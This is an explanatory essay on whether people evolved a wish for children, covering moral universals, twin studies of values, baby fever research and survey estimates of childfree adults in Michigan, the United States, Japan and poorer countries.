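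Much later, some of our ancestors became able to plan. Yudkowsky argues that they used this ability to get what they already found rewarding, because adding planning to the existing rewards took far less genetic change than replacing them all with a concern for fitness. By then, selection for fitness alone had produced what he calls "a thousand shards of desire", including love of one's children, curiosity, music and play. Tooby and Cosmides deny that a creature concerned only with fitness is possible, even in principle. Yudkowsky thinks it is possible, but that selection had no easy way of producing one.

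The essay is an informal argument about a history that nobody observed. Experiments on animals give better support for its central claim, that the steps towards reproduction are rewarding in themselves. The American psychologist Harry Harlow gave infant rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered with soft cloth. Even infants who got all their milk from the wire mother clung to the cloth one most of the time. Contact was evidently rewarding whether or not food came with it, although many psychologists in the 1950s believed that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them. Harlow had also found that monkeys would repeatedly work at mechanical puzzles without a food reward.

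People may have another reason to value friendship and loyalty for their own sake. A friend who calculated the return on every favour would leave when you became too ill to repay. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that people therefore look for partners whose loyalty does not depend on calculation, so sincerely loyal people attract better partners. The philosopher David Wong similarly suggests, in his comment on Curry and colleagues, that finding relationships satisfying for their own sake may itself be an adaptation for cooperation. If so, people who felt affection benefited partly because they were not seeking a benefit.

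A means can also become an end within one lifetime. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy in 1937. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes rich on land, and still longs for the sea. Unlike the sailor, people who love their friends or enjoy music usually did not begin with another purpose.

### Do all societies share some moral values?

If morality consists of solutions to problems that all societies face, some moral values should be found everywhere. Curry and colleagues tested this for seven kinds of behaviour. They sampled 60 societies in six regions of the world from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained observer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

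The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The three then resolved all their disagreements by discussion. This left 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were favourable.

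| Behaviour | Favourable judgements | Share of the 60 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% |
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% |

The one unfavourable judgement came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed that they approved of respecting property. The researchers found the value of dividing resources in only 15 per cent of societies, but the other 85 per cent may still have a sense of fairness, because the definition was narrow and the researchers found more of the seven values in societies about which they had more text.

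The result is good evidence against the view that moral rules vary without limit, but the figure of 961 out of 962 exaggerates its strength. The readers counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. On dividing resources, the independent reader at first agreed with the other two hardly more often than chance would predict, because that reader had also counted sharing in general. Curry and colleagues also accept that people may condemn cooperation when it obstructs a larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say what would count against the theory.

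A search for seven approved behaviours also cannot show that morality contains nothing else. Bloom mentions sex and the treatment of the dead as other moral concerns, and thinks hitting someone without provocation may be a more basic wrong than any on the list. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and the idea of purity. Curry and colleagues answer that hitting is wrong when it breaks cooperation and acceptable in punishment or self-defence.

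In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the test to 256 societies by using a computer program to count how often certain words occurred in descriptions of each society. To build the word list, they wrote down words for keeping or breaking each of the seven rules, asked colleagues for more, and added related words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. They then removed words that had been added because of a second meaning. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. They report that the counts for the original 60 societies were valid when checked against the human readers' coding.

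The larger number of societies adds less than it might seem to, because the 256 include the original 60, Curry worked on both studies, and both depend on the same archive. Word counts also partly reflect how anthropologists write English. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that such databases have systematic gaps and represent the world's cultures unevenly. Researchers who begin with a list of values may also miss what a society cares about most. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead starts from traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment to see what categories emerge.

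Societies can share values and still rank them differently, so neither study shows that all societies have the same morality. Curry and colleagues could not measure ranking, but they had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others put the group first. Revenge was an overwhelming duty in some societies, while people in others thought keeping the group united was more important.

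### Why individuals rank values differently

People within one society also differ in their priorities. Many psychologists measure these differences with Shalom Schwartz's scheme. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* explains that it distinguishes ten basic values by the goal behind each. Power is about status and control over others, self-direction is about independence of thought and action, benevolence is concern for people one is close to, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. The other six are achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition, conformity and security. *What do we need kids for?*, a study of values and reasons for having children, describes how the ten values conflict along two dimensions. Concern for others conflicts with the pursuit of one's own success, and openness to change conflicts with the wish to keep things as they are.

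Twin studies can test whether children get their priorities from their parents' teaching. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, gave Schwartz's questionnaire to 271 pairs of German twins aged seven to eleven. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, describe this as one of several studies that point to a genetic contribution. They themselves studied 174 pairs of Israeli twins aged seven, well before adolescence, when theorists had often thought values form.

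Studies that include parents can separate upbringing from genes more directly. Suppose genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in how much people value tradition. Parents and children share half of the genes that vary between people, so if the same genes matter at both ages and upbringing has no effect, the correlation between parents' and children's values should be about 0.2. A higher correlation would suggest that parents also pass on the value by teaching or example. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) used this kind of reasoning to study eight values in 399 pairs of twins aged seven to eleven, 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. They found that children resembled their parents mainly because of shared genes, but that the largest source of differences was environmental influences that family members do not share.

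This finding fits poorly with theories that give families the main role in instilling values. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020), which reviewed all the published twin studies of values, also discusses a possible discrepancy with research on how parents socialise children. However, the estimates for unshared experience include measurement error, which may be large when seven-year-olds rate their own values. Twins in one country also grow up with much the same laws and institutions, so these studies cannot measure how much a culture contributes to the values all its members share.

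### When another value comes before having children

A person's ranking of values matters most when two of them conflict. Florence Nightingale, the English reformer of nursing, faced such a conflict in 1849, at twenty-nine. Richard Monckton Milnes, a politician and writer, had courted her for years, and she was strongly attracted to him. For a woman of her class, refusing marriage meant giving up the prospect of children.

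She refused, and explained why in a private note. She wrote that he would satisfy her intellectual nature and her "passional" nature, but not her moral and active nature, because as his wife she would spend her life on society and household affairs. Several of the processes described above could have contributed to her moral and active nature. Care for the sick may draw on feelings that selection favoured because they helped relatives and friends. Christianity had given her an ideal of service, and she had believed since she was sixteen that God was calling her to it.

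Florence Nightingale trained with a Protestant nursing community at Kaiserswerth in Germany in 1851, and three years later she took charge of the nurses in the British army's hospitals during the Crimean War. She never married or had children, and she died in 1910 at the age of ninety.

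## Is there an evolved wish for children?

A couple who stop using contraception because they want a baby have a desire that their desire for sex does not explain. In *Reflections on Demographic, Evolutionary, and Genetic Approaches*, Hobcraft recalls that he and his fellow demographer Kathleen Kiernan asked in 1995 whether evolution had predisposed people to have sex or to reproduce. Before contraception, either disposition would have led to children, so the fact that our ancestors had children does not show which one evolved. The two can be distinguished only when people can have sex without conceiving.

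### What selection may have supplied

The simplest answer is that no wish for children evolved because people did not need one to reproduce. Elgar (2015), in *Maternal instinct and biology*, argues that sexual desire led to pregnancy and that a separate set of responses made mothers care for the baby. A hungry infant triggers its mother's release of oxytocin, a hormone that makes her milk flow and strengthens her bond with the child. Virgin mice injected with oxytocin could learn to respond to pups' distress calls, which they could not do before. If Elgar is right, contraception leaves sexual desire unchanged and makes having a child depend on other things, such as money, a partner's wishes and local custom. People who never have a child would not necessarily feel that anything is missing, and no evolved wish for children would keep birth rates above a minimum level.

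In *The Limits to Low Fertility*, Foster (2000) proposes that people evolved a disposition to nurture. Because people can notice this disposition, they can turn it into a conscious wish for a child. Foster expected this "need to nurture", together with social pressure, to make most women want at least one child, and thought that birth rates in rich countries had probably reached their lower limit. The need is not for a particular number of children, and a person could presumably satisfy some of it by adopting, teaching small children or keeping a dog.

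Other researchers think selection may have produced a longing for a baby itself. *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making* (Brase and Brase, 2012) defines this longing, popularly called baby fever, as a visceral physical and emotional desire to have a baby. The Finnish researcher Anna Rotkirch has written about it since 2007. If such a longing evolved, people who use contraception should sometimes feel drawn towards pregnancy without having planned it, especially in circumstances that once favoured a birth. Hobcraft points out that very low birth rates would then require strong contrary desires to suppress it. Contraception and a mild preference for a smaller family would be enough to produce such rates if people had evolved only a desire for sex.

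All three accounts allow for exceptions, so each is compatible with a survey Elgar mentions, in which nearly 10 per cent of more than 7,000 Australian women in their twenties did not want children.

### Would a longing for a baby have been useful?

Foster argued that a desire for sex was enough to ensure births, so selection is unlikely to have added a separate mechanism for the same purpose. Hobcraft finds this persuasive. The argument is good if it only mattered that births happened, but weaker if their timing mattered too. Rotkirch (2026) argues in *Think about it all the time* that because pregnancy and child-rearing are very demanding for women, young women's bodies and minds evolved to respond to "reproductive cues", or signs that it is a good or bad time to have a child. The body clearly does this to some extent, since a woman with very little body fat stops menstruating.

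A longing for a baby could do something similar only if our ancestors had some influence over when they conceived. They had a little, because they could look for a partner or leave one, have sex more or less often, and wean a child earlier or later (breastfeeding suppresses ovulation). The longing could therefore have been useful, but that does not show that it evolved.

Rotkirch and two colleagues looked for effects of such cues in Finnish population registers, using parents born between 1960 and 1980. Those who had lost a parent or sibling had their first child earlier than others, and those for whom parenthood meant a greater loss of income had it later. Rotkirch suggests that a death in the family may signal a short life expectancy or a shortage of future helpers. The results fit her theory, but they can also be explained without a special emotion. A bereaved daughter may decide to start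 a family soon, and someone who would lose income may wait for a pay rise as part of ordinary planning.

Hobcraft and Kiernan also objected that a strong innate wish for children would not explain why so many societies and religions developed strong norms in favour of having them. The anthropologist James Frazer had made the same kind of objection to Westermarck's account of incest, asking why a society would forbid what nobody wants to do. One reply is that norms often serve people other than those who follow them. Hobcraft notes that elders in many cultures arrange marriages with an eye to status and inheritance, and that parents and in-laws press for an early first birth. A girl of seventeen may want children some day but not want one now by the man her father has chosen. The norms therefore do not disprove an evolved wish, but they show that high birth rates in the past could have had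 other causes.

### Tenderness towards the young

The evidence is much better on how people respond to existing babies. Psychologists call the mechanisms behind these responses the parental care motivational system. It makes people protect and nurture the young, and its characteristic emotion is tenderness. It responds to infant features such as big eyes and a small nose, which the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz described in 1943. Kittens and puppies have these features and activate it too. In experiments by Sherman, Haidt and Coan (2009), people without children who looked at photographs of kittens and puppies then did better at a task requiring careful movements than those who looked at photographs of grown cats and dogs.

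Parents score higher than non-parents on questionnaires about tenderness and care, and women score higher than men, but scores vary a good deal within each group. Elgar says that the hormonal response that makes a mother feed her child occurs only during pregnancy and after birth. People can evidently feel tenderness without either, so childbirth is not the only source of care for the young. This supports Foster's premise, since a disposition to nurture can lead people to want a child only if they have that disposition before they become parents.

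Beall and Schaller (2017), in *Evolution, motivation, and the mating/parenting trade–off*, investigated how this system interacts with sexual motivation. Biologists often assume that time and energy spent finding mates are not available for looking after offspring, so Beall and Schaller expected each motive to weaken the other.

The researchers began with a survey of 2,252 Americans. People with a more favourable attitude to casual sex liked children slightly less, felt slightly less caring towards them, and felt less tenderness when a child was being difficult, for example crying on an aeroplane. The associations were very weak, with standardised coefficients between −0.09 and −0.14, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. The researchers found no association with tenderness in pleasant situations. Contrary to their hypothesis, people who favoured casual sex were slightly more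 inclined to protect children from harm.

Two experiments tested whether arousing one motive temporarily reduces the other. In one, 92 students without children saw captioned photographs of either abandoned puppies and kittens or abandoned furniture, then rated their attitudes to casual sex on a seven-point scale. Women averaged 2.57 after seeing the animals and 3.64 after seeing the furniture. Men's averages were almost the same, at 3.83 and 3.93. The difference between the sexes was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that women and men react differently. The result needs repeating with more people, as Beall and Schaller say, and some of the test statistics they report do not match the accompanying p-values.

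The other experiment had 308 heterosexual participants, some of them parents. They imagined either a sexual encounter with an attractive stranger or a walk through a suburb, then rated on a six-point scale how they felt about a photograph of a baby. Tenderness averaged 3.87 after the imagined encounter and 4.46 after the imagined walk, and the difference was similar in both sexes.

If these results hold up, sexual desire and tenderness towards babies are separate motives that can compete. That would be consistent with Elgar's view that sexual desire produced births and tenderness kept children alive. However, Beall and Schaller don't report whether anyone wanted a child, and their reason for using baby animals with the students suggests that tenderness doesn't lead directly to that wish. They thought human babies might also make people of that age think about how impractical or unappealing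 parenthood would be.

### Who is interested in babies?

If interest in infants makes people want children, it might be strongest at the ages when people usually have them. Maestripieri and Pelka (2002), in *Sex Differences in Interest in Infants across the Lifespan*, measured this interest in 112 Americans aged between 6 and 75, whom they mostly approached in places such as parks, restaurants and airports. Each person saw twenty pairs of pictures, one of an infant and one of an adult, and had about five seconds to choose the one they preferred. Half the pairs were photographs and half were silhouettes of faces, and each half included both animals and humans. Participants also answered questions, such as what they would do if a baby they didn't know were at a party.

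Females showed more interest in infants than males on every measure. Their preference for infant silhouettes was strongest in childhood and declined with age (r = −0.33), while male interest stayed fairly stable. Maestripieri and Pelka suggest that girls evolved an interest in babies because it gave them practice before they had their own. Among monkeys and apes, young females are the most eager to handle infants, and those that get more practice become better mothers later.

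The decline is hard to reconcile with theories in which girls simply learn a social role, because those theories predict that women's interest will stay high or increase as they take on the role. However, the study compared people of different generations rather than following the same people as they aged. The age groups were small, with only ten women in the oldest. Participants also had to choose between an infant and an adult, so older women may have liked the infants as much as girls did but liked the adults more than girls did.

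Interest in babies was also distinct from the wish to have one. When asked about the future, 50 of 60 females (83 per cent) and 37 of 49 males (76 per cent) were interested in having children or willing to have them. The difference was not statistically significant, though a sample of this size could easily miss a modest one. If selection favoured interest in babies because it taught girls to look after them, that interest may have little to do with wanting a baby in adulthood. This pattern fits an evolved disposition to nurture children better than an evolved longing to have them.

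### Baby fever

Brase and Brase looked for the longing for a baby in questionnaires completed by 337 college students and 853 other young adults. According to Live Science, the first of their three studies, with 80 undergraduates, established that people experience baby fever. Both sexes reported it. Women said they wanted a baby more often than they wanted sex, and men said the opposite. If the longing were just a by-product of sexual desire, one would expect whichever sex wants sex more often to want babies more often too.

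They also asked what made people want or not want a baby. GoodTherapy reports that three factors consistently underlay the answers: pleasant experiences with children, unpleasant experiences with them, and trade-offs with other things in life. The resulting questionnaire, the *Attitude towards Babies Scale (ABS)*, has 24 items and a separate average score for each factor, so a person can score high on both pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

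*Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (Rotkirch, Basten and colleagues, 2012) found that men and women in Finland commonly reported having felt an intense longing for a child at least once. Women were more likely than men to have felt it, and to have felt it frequently.

Rotkirch has since compared Finnish surveys that asked when the longing first appeared. Most people said it came when they were trying to conceive, in their youth, or in no particular situation. About one in seven traced it to falling in love or being in a steady relationship, and about as many to the birth of a friend's or relative's child. These two triggers are what one would expect of a mechanism that responds to having a partner and to signs that other people are managing to raise children. But people were recalling feelings from years earlier, and those who first felt the longing while trying to conceive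 had presumably already decided to have a child, so their longing may have resulted from the decision.

### Genes and the number of children

Genetic differences may affect how many children people have or how much they want them. In 1999 the demographer Hans-Peter Kohler, with Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen, studied this in Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910 and between 1953 and 1964. Among women born in the 1870s, genetic differences explained very little of the variation in number of children. They explained much more among women born in the 1880s, less among later births in the older group, and mattered again among women born between 1953 and 1964. Among men born in the 1880s, they explained none of the variation. Hobcraft reviews this work in detail.

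Kohler and his colleagues connected this with the spread of birth control. They argued that while couples did little to limit births, family size depended largely on traits such as fecundity, the physical capacity to conceive, and that long selection had left little genetic variation in those traits. Once women could influence the size of their families, differences in how much they wanted children began to affect how many they had. The three concluded that "fertility motivation rather than fecundity is subject to genetic variation."

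Hobcraft thinks they read too much into the data. The registry began only in 1954, when twins born in 1870 were 84, so some information came from the other twin or from relatives. There were only about 600 pairs of each sex for the years 1870 to 1889, and their recorded numbers of children seem too low for Danes of that time. Each estimate averaged several neighbouring birth years, so a single odd year could have produced the apparent rise. It is also unclear why women born in the 1880s should have had more say over births than those born in the 1890s.

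A later analysis by the same researchers, of how early women born between 1945 and 1968 had started having children, had a similar problem. Among the oldest women, the family home accounted for 50 per cent of the variation and genes for none, while among the youngest the figures were reversed. Under the twin formula, a change in one correlation, which is measured with considerable error, can produce this reversal. If identical and fraternal twins both correlate at 0.5, heritability is 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and the share due to the home is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the correlation between fraternal twins falls to 0.25 while that between identical twins stays the same, heritability becomes 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5 and the share due to the home becomes zero.

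Even a reliable estimate of heritability would be about births, not wishes. Hobcraft's example is a genetic tendency to take risks, which could lead people to have sex early and use contraception carelessly, and so to have more children without wanting more. Kohler and his colleagues came closer to measuring motivation by using the age at which people said they had first tried for a baby. If genes affected births mainly through motivation, one might expect this age to be more heritable than births were, but Hobcraft saw no clear sign of that.

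The American psychiatrist Warren Miller tried to separate wishes from births more carefully. In his scheme, lasting dispositions to feel positive or negative about having children give rise to desires. People turn these desires into intentions after considering their partner and circumstances, and only then act. A woman may therefore strongly desire a child but not intend to have one. In 2000, Miller and four colleagues published tests of genetic influences on childbearing motivation. Hobcraft counted this as progress in concepts and measurement, but still thought researchers understood the motivation to have children much less well than the biology of conception.

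If Kohler and his colleagues are right that differences in the motivation to have children began to affect family size only when couples started to plan it, selection may have had little effect on those differences before then. That would fit the view that a desire for sex had been enough to lead people to reproduce.

### Could people simply learn to want children?

People may also want children because those around them have children and approve of having them. Rotkirch cites several studies in which people were more likely to have a child after their siblings, friends, neighbours or colleagues had one. The share of Finns who had ever felt baby fever was much lower in 2023 than in 2007. Sixteen years is far too short for genetic change to explain the drop. Either fewer people were having the feeling or fewer were willing to report it.

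An evolved longing could still have become rarer if its triggers became rarer. Rotkirch notes that people named much the same triggers in both years, as expected if the mechanism had stayed the same while people met fewer babies or had less stable relationships. But people could also learn from friends with babies that parenthood is normal and pleasant, so an evolved longing and social learning both predict that the wish will spread among friends.

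Nelson-Coffey and Cavanaugh (2022) tested the effect of such examples by experiment. Young adults who saw pictures of happy moments between parents and children reported a stronger wish for a baby than those in control groups, largely because the pictures aroused empathy. UBC's *Baby fever* (2022), a university news report, adds that the effect was still there three days later and that pictures of children behaving badly had little effect. The weak response to bad behavior is only weak evidence against the idea that people were just learning from the pictures what parenthood is like. Learning should have made the bad moments off-putting, but Cavanaugh suggests that people without children may find such scenes funny. Nor does the lasting effect show that the wish for a baby evolved, since an advertisement can also make people want a car for days.

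Better evidence comes from cases where upbringing and biology can be separated, and Maestripieri and Pelka describe two. Young female rhesus monkeys show more interest in infants than males do by the end of their first year, although their mothers treat sons and daughters much alike. Girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia are exposed to unusually high levels of male hormones before birth. Their parents report that they are less interested in infants than their sisters are, who grow up in the same family. Parents may treat a daughter with a medical condition differently, but together the two cases are fairly good evidence that social learning does not fully explain interest in infants.

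No comparable evidence exists for the wish to have a child, because monkeys cannot report whether they want one. The case for an evolved disposition to nurture is therefore much stronger than the case for a distinct longing for children. Whether people disposed to nurture come to want a child probably depends a good deal on what they see around them. Foster's stronger prediction, that birth rates had already reached their lower limit in 2000, has not held in Finland, where births fell during the 2010s and childlessness rose steeply. Many of the people without children may still have wanted one, so the fall does not refute her claim that most women will want a child. It would be useful to test whether regular contact with babies increases the wish for a child among people whose friends all have the same opinion of parenthood. Rotkirch knows of no research on how changes in contact with babies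 affect people in cities.

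## How many people do not want children, and why?

A fall in births, like the recent one in Finland, does not by itself show that fewer people want children. Someone without children may be planning to have them, be undecided, have wanted them but been unable to have them, or never have wanted any. Many people had no children in the past, too. According to the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, many women in the nineteenth-century United States reached old age without a family of their own, because people married late and strongly disapproved of births outside marriage. These facts don't show how many of the women had wanted children.

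### Three questions

Most of the recent figures come from Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal, psychologists at Michigan State University. *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults* (Neal and Neal, 2022) used a survey of 1,500 adults in Michigan from September 2021. People who had never had biological, step- or adopted children were asked whether they planned to have any. Those who said yes counted as "not yet parents", and those who didn't know counted as undecided. Those who said no were then asked whether they wished they had or could have children. People who said yes to this counted as childless, those who didn't know as ambivalent, and those who said no as childfree.

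A nun who would have liked a child but keeps her vows would therefore count as childless, as would an infertile woman who wants a baby. An infertile man who does not want children would count as childfree.

The third question is about present wishes, so a man of sixty who longed for children at thirty but no longer minds having none would answer no and count as childfree. There may be many people like him. *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children* (Minkin, Horowitz and Aragão, 2024), a Pew Research Center report, found that 38 per cent of Americans aged fifty or over without children had wanted them at some time. Another 32 per cent had never wanted any, and 25 per cent had not been sure.

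Older fertility statistics could not separate these groups. Some researchers knew only whether a woman had given birth. Others also knew whether she could have children, and counted her as childfree if she did not want any and was either fertile or sterilised for contraception. They counted women who were infertile for other reasons as childless, even if they had never wanted a child. *Prevalence and characteristics of childfree adults in Michigan (USA)* (Neal and Neal, 2021) lists the resulting estimates, which range from 2.2 per cent of married women in the 1970s to 9 per cent of women in 1995. Most of these studies left out men.

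Small changes in the questions also affect the estimate. In their first Michigan survey, in May 2020, Neal and Neal classified 27 per cent of adults as childfree. People could not answer "I don't know" to the second and third questions, so some who were unsure may have said no. When they added that option in 2021, the figure was 21.64 per cent.

### Percentages of what?

Childfree people made up 21.64 per cent of all adults in Michigan, and parents made up 49.62 per cent. The rest were undecided (9.9 per cent), planning to have children (9.58), childless (5.72) or ambivalent (3.55). Among adults who were not parents, 43 per cent were childfree (21.64 / 50.38).

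The share of nonparents who are childfree also depends on the ages surveyed. Nonparents of twenty often plan to have children later, while those of sixty hardly ever do, so the share will be smaller in a survey that stops at 44 than in one that includes older people. Among Michigan women under forty without children, 30 per cent were childfree, 37 per cent planned to have children and 27 per cent were undecided.

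*The spatial distribution of the U.S. childfree population* (Neal and Neal, 2026) is the largest American study of where childfree people live. It covers 20,118 adults in all fifty states, who answered an online survey in the autumn of 2024. The childfree share of all adults ranged from 9.4 per cent in Louisiana to 22.0 per cent in California. Neal and Neal also calculated that 31.2 per cent of the country's nonparents aged 18 to 44 were childfree, to check their data against the National Survey of Family Growth, a long-running government survey, which had given 29.4 per cent for 2023. Only the state percentages include parents, so comparing Louisiana's 9.4 per cent with the national 29.4 per cent would greatly exaggerate how unusual Louisiana is.

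| Survey | Year | Share of whom | Childfree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 2021 | All adults | 21.64% |
| Michigan | 2021 | All nonparents | 43% (calculated above) |
| Michigan | 2021 | Women under 40 without children | 30% |
| Family Growth | 2002 | Nonparents up to age 44 | 14% |
| Family Growth | 2023 | Nonparents up to age 44 | 29% |
| Fifty states | 2024 | All adults, by state | 9.4% to 22.0% |
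| Fifty states | 2024 | Nonparents aged 18 to 44 | 31.2% |

Even specialists can lose track of which group a percentage describes. *Prevalence of childfree adults before and after Dobbs v Jackson in Michigan* (2024), another study by the Neals, gives the childfree share of American men aged 15 to 49 as 9.9 per cent in 2012 and 20.2 per cent in 2018. Neal and Neal (2023), who repeated the 2021 Michigan survey, describe what seems to be the same rise as occurring among men *without children*.

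The figures for single states are also imprecise. Respondents to the fifty-state survey came from online panels that filled quotas. Neal and Neal weighted the answers to match each state's population, but the margin of error is still typically about four percentage points either way. Louisiana and California clearly differ, but most states in the middle of the ranking can't be told apart.

Personal characteristics predicted whether people were childfree much better than the state they lived in did. Neal and Neal estimated a 3 per cent chance of being childfree for a conservative, partnered, non-white woman of thirty in an average state, and a 44 per cent chance for a liberal, single white man of fifty. Being single was the strongest predictor, though this may be partly because people who do not want children have less reason to marry.

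### Is the share growing?

Michigan State University's *MSU study finds number of US nonparents who never want children is growing* (2025) describes the Neals' analysis of seven rounds of the National Survey of Family Growth, with 80,000 participants. Between 2002 and 2023, the share of nonparents who never want children rose from 14 to 29 per cent, while the share who planned to have children fell from 79 to 59 per cent. The share in all other groups rose from 7 to 12 per cent. One of these groups, people who want children but cannot have them, remained small and stable.

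Postponement alone would not produce this pattern. If people were only having children later, more nonparents would be planning to have them, and the childfree share of nonparents would fall. Nonparents have also become more common. Bridge Michigan, a news site, cites an analysis in which the share of American women aged 25 to 44 who had never given birth rose from 28 per cent in 2012 to nearly 35 per cent in 2022. If the childfree are a growing share of a growing group, their share of everyone in these age groups has probably risen faster than their share of nonparents.

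Very few schoolboys are fathers, so figures for them avoid most of this difficulty. Among American boys in their last year of high school, the childfree share rose from 1.7 per cent in 2000 to 6.2 per cent in 2019.

Part of the growth may come from people being more open about not wanting children. Neal told Bridge Michigan that being childfree has become a little less stigmatised, so some people may only now feel comfortable admitting it. The surveys cannot show how large this effect is.

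### The reasons people give

Minkin and colleagues surveyed 770 American nonparents under fifty who thought they were unlikely ever to have children, and asked them about ten possible reasons. Fifty-seven per cent said a major reason was that they just didn't want to. Other major reasons were wanting to focus on other things, such as a job or interests (44 per cent), concern about the state of the world (38), being unable to afford a child (36), concern about the environment (26) and not really liking children (20). Women were more likely than men to say they just didn't want to (64 per cent compared with 50).

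The answer "I just don't want to" does not explain why a person doesn't want children, but it does distinguish her from someone who wants a baby and can't afford one.

Among the 2,542 nonparents aged fifty or over, the most common major reason was instead that it just never happened (39 per cent), followed by not finding the right partner (33) and not wanting children (31). This difference does not show that not wanting children is mostly a new attitude, because the two groups were chosen differently. The younger group of 770 excluded people who said they were likely to have children. A woman of thirty who hopes to meet someone and start a family would therefore have been left out. If she never meets anyone, she will belong to the older group at fifty, and may well say that it just never happened.

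In *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, the sociologist Philip Cohen (2026) looked at how the younger group's reasons overlapped. He combined not wanting children, not liking them and wanting to focus on other things into one category. Sixty-seven per cent gave at least one of these as a major reason, and 14.5 per cent gave no major reason outside the category. Concern about the environment or the state of the world was a major reason for 40 per cent, but the only one for 1.3 per cent. Cost was a major reason for about 36 per cent and the only one for less than 1 per cent. By contrast, about half of those who cited infertility or other medical problems gave no other major reason.

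Cohen concludes that cost and the environment are secondary. That is plausible, but the overlap between people's reasons can't establish it, because one reason may have produced another. A man who has worried about money since his teens may never have let himself want a child, and he would select both cost and not wanting children as reasons. To find out whether cost matters to him, researchers would need to know whether he would want a child if he were rich. Cohen also warns that reasons for having no children may differ from reasons for having one instead of three, and that people who have none are not the main cause of falling birth rates.

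### When people decide, and whether they change their minds

Most childfree people say they decided early. In the 2021 Michigan survey, 34 per cent said they had decided in their teens, 32 per cent in their twenties and 17 per cent in their thirties. About 4 per cent said they had known before they were ten. The repeat survey in April 2022 gave very similar results. In the 1970s, researchers estimated that only a third decided early and that most decided after putting off parenthood for other reasons.

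Neal and Neal point out that these figures somewhat exaggerate how many people decide early, because a childfree woman of 25 can only have decided at 25 or younger. They note that studies following the same women over time have also found that most of those who never had children already expected, before they were thirty, to have none. However, expecting to have no children is not quite the same as not wanting them.

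Neal and Neal conclude that most people who say they don't want children do not change their minds, although they are often told they will. In the 2022 survey, childfree adults who had decided in their teens were 45 on average. Neal and Neal argue that if people who decided early usually changed their minds, those who were still childfree would be mostly young, since the older ones would have become parents.

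The argument is weaker than it seems, because the average age of 45 that Neal and Neal found is compatible with a great deal of mind-changing. If 100 people born in each year decided as teenagers not to have children, and half of them changed their minds at thirty, a population aged 20 to 79 would include 1,000 early deciders in their twenties, with an average age of 24.5, and 2,500 older ones, with an average age of 54.5. The average for the whole group would be about 46, compared with 49.5 if nobody had changed their mind. Only studies that follow people for years can measure how many do. Some adults also change in the other direction and stop wanting a child after a long delay.

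In the 2022 survey, childfree adults aged seventy or over were no less likely than parents of that age to agree that they would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over. The childfree group was small, and because the question was about life in general, the result is only indirect evidence on whether people regret having no children.

### Europe, Japan and poorer countries

Szalma, Heers and Tanturri (2025) say in *Measuring attitudes towards voluntary childlessness* that being childfree is becoming more common in Europe too. They studied attitudes towards it by comparing answers to two questions in 27 European countries: whether people approve of someone who chooses never to have children, and whether they think a man or woman needs children to be fulfilled. Acceptance was higher on both measures in countries with less gender inequality. In countries where more people had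 no children, more people approved of the choice, but people were no more likely to think that one can be fulfilled without children.

Japan has unusually detailed surveys. *Sample, time, and wording effects on estimating the prevalence of childfree adults* (Neal and Neal, 2024) collected 83 estimates, ranging from 1 to 40 per cent, from five national surveys there. About 90 per cent of the variation was associated with the sex, marital status and age of the people sampled, the year, and the wording of the question. Asking whether people *expected* to have children gave estimates more than twice as high as asking whether they *wanted* them, probably because people who want a child but have given up hope also expect none. With these differences taken into account, 5.64 per cent of Japanese adults aged 18 to 50 were childfree in 2020, compared with about 20 per cent of all adults under forty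 in Michigan. The questions differed, but a country can clearly have a low birth rate, as Japan does, without a large childfree population.

The share of people who do not want children varies widely among poorer countries. *Prevalence and predictors of childfree people in developing countries* (Neal and Neal, 2025) used health surveys of about two million people in 51 countries and counted as childfree anyone who had no children and gave zero as their ideal number. Among single women aged 15 to 29, the share averaged 3.3 per cent and ranged from 0.3 per cent in Liberia to 15.6 per cent in Papua New Guinea. Even neighbouring countries could differ greatly, with 7.3 per cent in the Philippines and 0.4 per cent in Indonesia. Among women who had ever married, the share was below 1 per cent in every country. Being childfree was generally more common in countries with longer lives, more schooling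 and higher incomes, but it is not confined to rich countries, since 8.9 per cent of young single women in Ethiopia were childfree.

### Too fast for genetic change

Among single women of all ages in the Philippines, the childfree share rose from 4 or 5 per cent in 2013 to 10.6 per cent in 2022. Among American nonparents, the share doubled between 2002 and 2023, which is less than a generation. Americans who were 15 to 23 in 2002 were still in the surveyed age range in 2023, when they were 36 to 44.

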